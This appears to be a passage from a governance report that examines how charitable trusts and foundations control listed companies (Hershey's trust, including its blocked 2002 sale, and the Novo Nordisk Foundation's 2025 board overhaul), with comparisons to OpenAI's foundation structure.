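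Three companies are too few to show how the boards of listed PBCs usually behave. A better test would compare many listed PBCs with ordinary companies of similar size and industry, and look for decisions that favoured the public benefit at stockholders' expense.

### How a company leaves the form

A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) can give up that status by amending its charter. The board proposes the change, and holders of a majority of the voting power must approve it unless the charter sets a higher threshold. At Veeva, a simple majority would be about 82 million votes. Gassner, who has about 9% of the votes, could not block the change alone. If the directors refused to propose it, investors could first elect a board that would. A PBC can also lose the status by merging into an ordinary corporation.

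A listed company could not give up its benefit corporation status without disclosing it, but a private company might. Elon Musk founded the AI developer xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the form. In August 2025, CNBC reported that state records showed xAI had given up the status by May 2024, without announcing it. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, alleging that it had abandoned its mission. In a spring 2025 article, Fan and Nguyen still grouped xAI with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose unusual structures reflected concern about AI safety.

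## Hershey: a charity that controls a listed company

Veeva's stockholders can replace its whole board at one annual meeting. At The Hershey Company, the American maker of Hershey's and Reese's chocolate, a single charity has enough votes to replace most of the directors.

Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine set up a trust in 1909 to support a school for orphans near his chocolate factory in Pennsylvania. In 1918, after her death, he gave the trust most of his fortune, including control of the company. The trust's only beneficiary is still the school, now Milton Hershey School, which housed and taught about 2,000 disadvantaged children in 2016. The trust needs the company only as a source of money, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, which is supposed to make OpenAI serve a mission.

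### How the trust controls the company

A small firm, Hershey Trust Company, manages the trust's assets and votes its shares. The Hershey Company's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026) gives the holdings in March 2026:

| | Common stock | Class B stock | Both classes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes per share | 1 | 10 | |
| Shares in existence | 148.1 million | 54.6 million | 202.7 million |
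| Trust's part of the shares | 1.4% | More than 99.9% | 28.0% |
| Trust's part of the votes | 1.4% | More than 99.9% | 79.0% |

Holders of common stock, voting alone, elect one sixth of the directors, currently two of the eleven. Both classes vote together on the other nine, so the trust decides who fills those seats. Stockholders can act by written consent without a meeting. The company needs the trust's agreement to issue stock that would end the trust's majority.

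The trust has used this power to deal with poor results. *Hershey Trust Ousts Most of Company's Board Members* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2007) reports that in November 2007, after a weak year, eight company directors resigned on the same day amid a rift with the trust, which had already named their replacements.

### The two boards

Under Milton Hershey's deed, the trust company's directors also serve as the school's board of managers. The trust owns the trust company, so in practice the directors choose their own successors. The school's managers must approve how the trust company votes its Hershey shares, but this is a weak check because the same people sit on both boards.

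Three trustees are overlapping directors, who also sit on The Hershey Company's board. The eleven nominees at the company's annual meeting in May 2026 were:

| Nominees | Background | Whose votes decide |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Kraus (chair), Cordel Robbin-Coker, Harold Singleton | Trustees; careers in corporate finance, video games and investment management | The trust's |
| Kirk Tanner | The company's chief executive | The trust's |
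| Timothy Curoe, Deirdre Mahlan, Barry Nalebuff, Kevin Ozan, Marie Quintero-Johnson | Executives from farming, drinks and restaurant companies, and a Yale management professor | The trust's |
| Christopher Brandt, Guy Persaud | Executives from Chipotle and Procter & Gamble | Other investors' |

All the directors except Tanner, including the three trustees, count as independent under New York Stock Exchange rules. The trustees do not vote when the company's board considers a deal with the trust or the school. None of the eleven has made a career in running schools or in child welfare, although Kraus was valedictorian of the school's class of 1989, according to Hershey Trust Company's *Board of Directors*. The company sells snacks, so its board has little need for such expertise, while the trust's board needs it much more.

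The trust's influence over the company's board became more explicit in 2025 and 2026. In February 2025 the trust company recommended requiring directors in uncontested elections to win more votes for than against, and the board adopted the rule the next month. The board also separated the jobs of chair and chief executive. Kraus, who already chaired the trust company and the school, became the company's chair in August 2025. Since February 2026, the company's guidelines have required the trust company to agree to the board's choice of chair.

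Kraus therefore leads both the charity and the company it controls. If someone offered to buy the company, she would owe a duty to all its stockholders as a director and a duty to the school as a trustee. Those duties would conflict if, for example, the school needed cash quickly but other stockholders would gain by waiting for a better price.

### The attempt to sell the company in 2002

In 2002 Hershey stock made up more than 58% of the trust's assets. On 25 July the trust company announced that it was looking for a way to sell its controlling stake. It said it had to "comply with its fiduciary responsibilities to diversify and protect the assets" (Education Week, 2002). Diversifying, or spreading money over many investments, limits the damage if one company fails.

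Former pupils, local residents and Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, objected. Fisher, who was running for governor, went to the Orphans' Court, the county court that supervises trusts. He asked it to require court approval for any sale, and to bar the trustees from committing to one in the meantime.

Levy of the Associated Press reported that Fisher warned of a devastating loss of jobs and tax revenue. Fisher's deputy, Gerald Pappert, said there was "absolutely no support" for the idea that the trust needed to sell (Fox News). Richard Zimmerman, a former chief executive of the company, testified that a buyer would probably cut jobs and consider closing duplicate plants.

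The trustees answered that the deed gave them full power over the trust's investments and that the law required them to serve only the school. Their lawyer, Jack Stover, argued that the attorney general had no authority to ask for the order (Herald-Standard). The trustees also said that there was no sale to block because they were only exploring options, and that a delay could drive bidders away.

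Judge Warren Morgan barred them from committing to a sale on 4 September. The appeal court attached his opinion to its own, Colins (2002), in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*. Morgan called the claim that the trustees were only exploring options "an affront to the intelligence", since bids were due within weeks. He made three points about their reasons for selling:

- The school did not need the money. In 1999 the trust's own officers had told the court that its accumulated income, about $750 million, was more than enough to run the school forever.
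- Pennsylvania had introduced a duty to diversify in 1999, but had exempted trusts that already existed.
- The trustees had not explained why they could not sell some of the shares and keep control.

The trust could instead sell part of its stake and keep control of the company. Under the current charter, it keeps its ten-vote shares as long as it holds most of Class B and at least 15% of all the stock. It could convert and sell about 26 million shares, almost half its stake, and still have roughly 64% of the votes.

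Morgan also held that the attorney general has an "added responsibility" to ensure that a charity's actions for its beneficiaries are compatible with the interests of the wider public. The deed's power to sell did not allow trustees to act "without regard for adverse effects on others."

The appeal court upheld the order on 18 September, considering only whether Morgan had reasonable grounds for it. Judge Pellegrini dissented. He accepted that an attorney general may enforce a founder's wishes, but found nothing in the law that made the attorney general a "co-trustee" with a say in decisions the trustees had not yet made. Pellegrini wrote that Fisher's theory would allow the attorney general to become fully involved in running every charity in the state.

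The chewing gum company Wrigley offered $12.5 billion, but the trustees settled with Fisher and voted against selling, according to Fortune (2016) and a law review article by Komoroski. Morgan then dismissed his order as moot. He also told the trust to give the attorney general prompt written notice if it ever again intended to sell control, as PLANSPONSOR reported.

No court therefore decided whether an attorney general may stop an otherwise lawful sale to protect a town. But the case shows that he can end a sale without a final ruling, since an order that lasted only weeks was enough here.

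It also shows whose interests he may choose to defend. Fisher's main argument concerned workers and taxpayers, not the school's pupils. The workers and taxpayers could vote for governor, whereas the pupils were too young. Morgan tied the local interest to the founder's wishes, because Milton Hershey had built the town around his factory and cared about its residents as well as the school. However, Hershey had set up separate trusts for the residents, and this one had only the school as its beneficiary. (California's agreement with OpenAI protects a local interest too, by requiring notice before either headquarters leaves the state.)

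### What the blocked sale cost

In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, law professors Klick and Sitkoff (2008) tried to estimate the financial effect of Fisher's intervention. They used an event study, which compares how a share price moved after a piece of news with how it would probably have moved without it. Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30, or about 25%, on news of the proposed sale, then fell to $65.00 after the trustees abandoned the sale.

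Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale destroyed roughly $2.7 billion of stockholders' wealth. The trust owned about 31% of the stock, so its share of the loss would be around $840 million, or more than $600,000 for each of the 1,300 pupils then at the school. They argue that the intervention left the company with an inferior ownership structure and made society as a whole worse off. They also see it as evidence that state attorneys general supervise charities poorly.

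Local people valued the company differently. August Memmi, an elected official in the township, told Florida Trend that residents' parents and grandparents had worked for Milton Hershey, and that without the company "we lose a piece of our community". A share price does not measure that loss, or the wages that workers would have lost if a buyer had closed plants. Saving those wages may have been one reason bidders would pay more. The $2.7 billion is therefore a reasonable estimate of what stockholders lost, but a weaker guide to the effect on society.

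It is also uncertain how much the pupils lost, because the trust already had more income than it could spend on the school. An extra $840 million might have gone unspent. Sitkoff's argument about risk is stronger. In 2016, when the company still made up more than two thirds of the trust's investments, he told Fortune that money meant for needy children faced "needless risk that could be diversified away".

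Later events support both sides. In 2016 the food company Mondelez offered $23 billion for Hershey, almost twice Wrigley's bid, and Hershey's board turned it down. At the end of 2025 Hershey's market value was about $37 billion. But over the three years to December 2025, its stockholders lost 15.1%, including dividends, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies returned 82.5%. The good years do not prove that concentration was wise, because nobody in 2002 could have known they would come.

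Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* argues that a trustee could reasonably have supported or opposed the sale, but condemns the attorney general and the courts for turning trust law "upside down". That objection applies whatever the price, because if an attorney general can overrule trustees for the sake of a local economy, donors cannot be sure that their money will serve only the purpose they named.

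### The 2016 agreement

The attorney general's office has also intervened over the trustees' conduct. In 2003 it reached a settlement with the trust to limit self-dealing. In 2013, after an investigation into trustees' pay and the purchase of a golf course with school money, it reached a second agreement that limited pay. Robert Cavanaugh, a trustee, said in a PR Newswire statement that the attorney general had found no wrongdoing and that the purchase had been right for the school.

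By 2016 the office was again dealing with allegations of extravagance, self-dealing and ignored term limits, according to Fortune (2016). It was concerned that trustees had broken the 2013 pay limits, and the trust had spent millions of dollars on lawyers to investigate itself (Fernandez, 2016). Two of those investigations cleared the trustees (Nonprofit Issues, *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School*), but the trust had commissioned both.

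FOX43 (2016) reprinted the attorney general's announcement of the agreement that followed in July. Its main terms were:

- **Terms.** Trustees may serve for at most ten years, with a possible extension of up to one year. Three had to leave by the end of 2016 and two more by the end of 2017, which together made up half of the board.
- **Pay.** Trustees receive $110,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, or no more than $80,000 if they also sit on the board of The Hershey Company or of the trust's resort business. The chair may receive up to $30,000 extra.
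- **Recruitment.** The trust must give the attorney general 30 days' notice of each new trustee, with a résumé and any ties to sitting trustees. It must do its best to find people with expertise in children at risk, residential education, investment and property.
- **Overlap.** No more than three trustees may sit on The Hershey Company's board at once. The school's president and the trust company's chief executive may not sit on it at all.
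- **Property.** The trust must give 30 days' notice of property deals above $250,000.

The overlap rule lets the trust choose most of the company's directors, but most of those directors must come from outside the trust's board. OpenAI's agreements allow much more overlap. The pay rule does less to separate the two Hershey boards. An outside director of The Hershey Company earned $105,000 in cash and $170,000 in stock in 2025, far more than the trust pays. A trustee who also sits on the company's board could lose that seat if the trust sold control, which gives them a personal reason to oppose a sale.

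In 2016, unlike in 2002, the attorney general's office was protecting the school's money from possible misuse by the trustees. It said the agreement should not affect the company. But supervision by one elected official can be weakened by that official's own legal troubles. Kathleen Kane, the attorney general at the time, was under indictment for leaking grand jury information and had lost her licence to practise law. She was later convicted and resigned. Her office's charity lawyers handled the agreement.

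An association of former pupils had tried to supervise the trust itself, suing after the attorney general agreed to relax an earlier set of reforms. It lost because it had no standing. In the ruling, as quoted by Capital Research Center, the court called the association's concern "real and commendable" but no substitute for a legal interest, and said the trust had never provided for a "shadow board" of graduates.

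Shortly before the final terms came out, one graduate, Joseph Berning, complained that after fifteen years "we're right back where we started" (The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Critics Question Whether AG Office Demands Will Reform Hershey Trust* (2016)). The two earlier agreements had relied on many of the same trustees to change their behaviour, whereas the 2016 agreement removed half of them and set departure dates for the rest. Kraus, a trustee since January 2018, must leave the trust's board in January 2028 under the 2016 agreement's ten-year limit, or up to a year later if the board extends her term.

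## Novo Nordisk: a foundation that controls a drug company

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the diabetes and weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. Unlike Hershey's trust, it exists partly to keep its company strong. Its *Articles of Association* require it to provide "a stable basis" for the business and research of Novo Nordisk and Novonesis, a sister company that makes enzymes and microbes for industry. It must also support medical research, diabetes research at Danish hospitals, and other scientific, humanitarian and social causes.

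A Novo Nordisk Foundation director who puts the company's commercial strength first is therefore pursuing part of the foundation's mission, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's directors can favour OpenAI's commercial success only as a means to their mission.

### How the foundation controls the company

The foundation owns all of Novo Holdings, an investment company that owns the controlling A shares in Novo Nordisk. The A shares carry ten votes each and do not trade, while the B shares carry one vote each and trade in Copenhagen. Novo Holdings' *Fact Sheet* puts its stake at 28.1% of Novo Nordisk's shares and 77.3% of the votes. The A shares alone carry about 76% of the votes, based on the share counts in Novo Nordisk's *Notice convening Extraordinary General Meeting* (2025).

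A simple majority elects directors, so Novo Holdings can fill every board seat that shareholders control. It cannot amend the company's charter alone, because an amendment needs two thirds of the votes cast and two thirds of the capital represented at the meeting, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*. If every share were represented, Novo Holdings would need the holders of more than half of the remaining shares to agree.

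The foundation's board may never sell Novo Holdings or let it sell its A shares. The board may give up control of Novo Nordisk only to keep the business internationally competitive, for example through a merger. Two thirds of its directors and the state authority that supervises foundations must also agree. Hershey's trustees had no such rule in 2002, when they began looking for a buyer for the company.

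### How Danish law supervises foundations

The Novo Nordisk Foundation is an enterprise foundation, a self-governing Danish body that has no owners and controls one or more businesses. American law would generally stop a private foundation from holding so much of a company's voting stock. The foundation's *Foundation governance* explains that the Danish Business Authority checks that enterprise foundations follow the law and their own articles.

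The authority can call a meeting of the foundation's board. The foundation also needs regulators' approval before it votes to narrow the purposes of its companies. To change the foundation's own purposes, the board must agree unanimously and meet any legal requirements.

Unlike California's attorney general, the Danish authority can block a loss of control without going to court. However, the articles do not require its consent when the foundation replaces a company's directors.

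A Danish committee also publishes recommendations on foundation governance. Foundations must either follow each one or explain why they do not. Two of them concern the independence of a foundation's board:

- At least a third of the directors, leaving out employees' representatives, should be independent. Someone who was an executive of the foundation or a major subsidiary in the past three years would not normally qualify, nor would someone who has served for more than twelve years.
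- Most directors should not sit on the boards of the foundation's subsidiaries, unless the subsidiary is a wholly owned holding company.

The foundation reports that it follows both. It rejects only the recommendation that directors serve terms of two to four years. Its directors serve one-year terms, which it says makes it easier to coordinate appointments across the group.

### The three boards

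| | Foundation | Novo Holdings | Novo Nordisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Who chooses them | The six directors elected under the articles choose their own successors; employees elect four | The foundation | Shareholders elect eight, with Novo Holdings casting most of the votes; employees elect four |
| Chair | Lars Rebien Sørensen | Lars Green | Lars Rebien Sørensen |

The foundation's board is self-perpetuating, and a new member needs two thirds of the votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *FAQ* says two elected members must have experience from Novo group companies, two must have a background in medicine or natural science, and two must know business but be independent of the group.

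The six elected members on the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Board* page have more varied backgrounds than the directors of Meta or Veeva. Barbara Casadei is a cardiologist at Imperial College London, and Christopher Voigt is a biological engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Lars Munch chairs several Danish cultural and media foundations. Nana Bule Sejbæk was an executive at a large technology company, Green was Novonesis's chief financial officer, and Sørensen ran Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016. The members receive fixed fees, with the chair getting three times the basic amount, so their pay as foundation directors does not rise with the company's profits.

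Novo Holdings recruits people with careers in investment or the life sciences. It normally nominates two members of Novo Nordisk's board.

Employees also elect directors. None of the American companies in the earlier cases allows this, although Anthropic's staff may get a vote on one seat. Of the four employee-elected directors on the foundation's board, two work for Novo Nordisk, one for Novonesis and one for the foundation. They serve four-year terms and take no part in nominating the other directors.

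Each of Novo Nordisk's employee directors sits on the audit, pay, research and development, or people and governance committee. Désirée Jantzen Asgreen, a project director who joined the company in 1997, sits on the research and development committee. Employee directors can tell the board things that managers might leave out, but they depend on the company for their salaries, and Denmark's corporate governance rules do not count them as independent.

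The boards share few members. Sørensen sits on the boards of the foundation and Novo Nordisk, and Green sits on the boards of the foundation and Novo Holdings. Britt Meelby Jensen, who runs the medical device company Ambu, sits on the boards of Novo Holdings and Novo Nordisk. Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings, is also a director of Novo Nordisk.

### The dispute of 2025

In May 2025, Novo Nordisk announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would step down. Lars Rebien Sørensen would join the company's board, at first as an observer. In *Lars Rebien Sørensen to join the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*, the foundation said it planned to have him elected as a director the following March. Mike Doustdar became chief executive and in September announced a plan to transform the company.

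The foundation and the company's board then disagreed about who should oversee that plan. Board chair Helge Lund and his colleagues wanted to add a few directors with particular skills and keep the rest for continuity. The foundation wanted to replace many of the directors, and did not want to wait for the annual meeting in March. According to Fortune (2025), the dispute was about the pace of change.

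*Novo Nordisk Board Members leave*, in Nordic Life Science, quotes Lund's statement that it had "not been possible to reach a common understanding". Taking into account the foundation's majority of the votes, his board decided to call a special meeting for shareholders to elect new directors. Lund, the vice chair Henrik Poulsen and five independent directors would not stand for re-election. Kutay and the four employee directors stayed.

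The foundation gave its reasons the same day. Sørensen thanked the outgoing board for overseeing "years of unprecedented growth" but said Doustdar needed directors with new skills and perspectives, and soon, because the market was moving fast. The foundation also added direct-to-consumer sales and the American drug market to the list of areas in which the company's board should have experience.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed Sørensen as chair for two to three years. He was to help the new managers restore growth and find a successor to lead the company into the 2030s. He gave up the chair of Novo Holdings so that he would not lead all three boards at once.

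Other investors could vote at the meeting on 14 November but could not change the result, since Novo Holdings had more than three quarters of the votes. One of the foundation's candidates, the drug researcher Mikael Dolsten, had dropped out beforehand. That left five directors elected by shareholders, only two of whom were independent, although Novo Nordisk aimed for at least half.

The foundation handled the change more carefully than OpenAI's board handled Altman's dismissal in 2023. It named the replacements when it announced the departures, explained what it wanted them to do, and already had a chief executive it supported. It also faced much less risk that someone without votes could reverse its decision. But the company lost all its independent directors in one day.

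### What has happened since

Novo Nordisk (2026) announced that shareholders re-elected Sørensen in March 2026 and added three directors: Helena Saxon; Jan van de Winkel, who co-founded and runs the biotechnology company Genmab; and Ramona Sequeira, a former executive of the drug company Takeda. Three of the eight directors elected by shareholders now have ties to the foundation or Novo Holdings, so the board is again closer to what the company wanted.

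The foundation also counts the vice chair, Cees de Jong, as independent under the Danish definition, although he chairs Novonesis. But the foundation controls the votes that put him in both positions, so he might hesitate to oppose it at either company.

Executive turnover has continued. The chief financial officer, Karsten Munk Knudsen, will leave at the end of 2026 after 27 years at the company. Jeppesen and Vestergaard (2026), in *Otte udskiftninger på to år*, count him as the eighth member of the executive team to leave or announce a departure since spring 2025.

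The share price does not clearly show how well the new board is performing. Novo Holdings' assets fell from €142 billion to €93 billion in 2025, mainly because Novo Nordisk lost value, according to BioSpace's *Novo Holdings assets fell 34% in 2025 as its namesake drugmaker struggled* (2026). In early 2026 Novo Nordisk's market value reached its lowest level since before American regulators approved Wegovy in 2021. But the fall began before the new directors arrived and was one reason the foundation wanted them. A drug company may also need years to benefit from a better strategy.

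Reuters' *Novo Nordisk nominates Jan van de Winkel and Ramona Sequeira to board* (2026) says Sørensen has "a powerful dual role". The foundation's principles call for an independent chair at each company, but it describes his appointment as a temporary exception, justified by his knowledge of Novo Nordisk and the drug industry.

Majken Schultz chairs another large Danish foundation, the Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the brewer Carlsberg. She thinks the exception was a mistake. She told Kongskov (2026), in *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*, that the dispute had confirmed that her foundation should do the opposite. She said it should understand the brewer's market, have advisers ready for a crisis and make sure the company knows of any "red lines". On this view, a foundation can influence a company without putting its own chair in charge of the company's board.

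### Is the foundation's board fully independent?

Critics of OpenAI have cited the Novo Nordisk Foundation as a better model. In January 2026 The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported their argument that the foundation has "a fully independent board", established norms of transparency, and large, predictable grants. By then Sørensen had chaired both the foundation and the company for two months.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation counted four of its seven elected directors as independent in its *Statutory report on foundation governance* for 2025. One of the other three has since left, so the count is now four of six. The board also has four employee directors, so only four of its ten members have no current or recent tie to the group.

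The ties between the foundation and the company predate 2025. The foundation requires two directors with experience from the Novo group. Sørensen joined the foundation's board in 2017, the year after he stopped running Novo Nordisk, and became chair in 2018. His predecessor as chair, Sten Scheibye, had earlier chaired the company, as Grønnemann (2026) notes in *Sten Scheibye indstiller karrieren som formand*. Former leaders know the business well, but they may be slow to criticise strategies and colleagues they once chose.

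Sørensen's two positions make it harder to hold him to account. If the company did badly under him, the foundation would have to decide whether to replace him, and he chairs the foundation's board and its nominating committee. He must leave the room when either discusses his position. If the other nine directors then voted, the four independent directors would need one more vote for a majority, from Green or an employee director. Two of the employee directors work for the company Sørensen chairs.

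The critics' comparison still has some merit. One of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's ten directors sits on the company's board, whereas nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven sit on OpenAI's. Under the Danish recommendation against such overlap, a foundation with OpenAI's arrangement would have to explain it. The 2025 dispute is evidence that separate boards can disagree. If most of the foundation's directors had also sat on the company's board, they would have had to vote to remove themselves.

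The critics' point about grants also needs qualifying, because the foundation says its giving depends partly on the financial results of Novo Holdings, whose assets have just lost a third of their value. Like the OpenAI Foundation, it is tied to the fortunes of one company, but it has less freedom to sell its stake.

The dispute provides little evidence about whether a foundation would give up profit for a public purpose. Both sides wanted Novo Nordisk to grow again but disagreed about which directors could achieve that. A dispute over whether to cut a drug's price for patients who could not afford it would be a better test.

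### Research on foundation-owned companies

Foundations control several other large Danish companies, including Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. In theory such companies should do badly, because the foundations' directors do not keep the profits and no outsider can buy enough shares to replace them.

Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has tested this prediction with several co-authors. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), he and Caspar Rose compared foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen Stock Exchange with other listed companies and found that the foundation-owned companies performed at least as well.

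*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compares foundation-owned companies with other Danish businesses. The foundation-owned companies kept their managers longer, borrowed less and were more likely to survive.

Survival is a doubtful measure of success for foundation-owned companies. Companies often disappear because someone buys them, and many foundations, like Novo Nordisk's, cannot freely sell control. A company might therefore survive for decades under an owner that should have sold it. Founders are also more likely to leave a business to a foundation if it is already thriving, which could account for some of the good financial results.

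*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, by Henry Hansmann and Thomsen, bears more directly on overlapping boards. It compares 113 foundation-owned Danish companies with one another, using data from 2003 to 2008, and finds that those whose leadership was more separate from their foundation's tended to perform better financially. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that directors who do not run the company can judge it more objectively, as an outside owner would.

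This finding supports the foundation's usual rule of an independent company chair over the exception it made for Sørensen. It does not prove that separation causes good results, because a large and profitable company may more easily recruit two sets of capable directors. The study also measured financial performance, so it cannot show whether separate boards make a company more faithful to a public mission.
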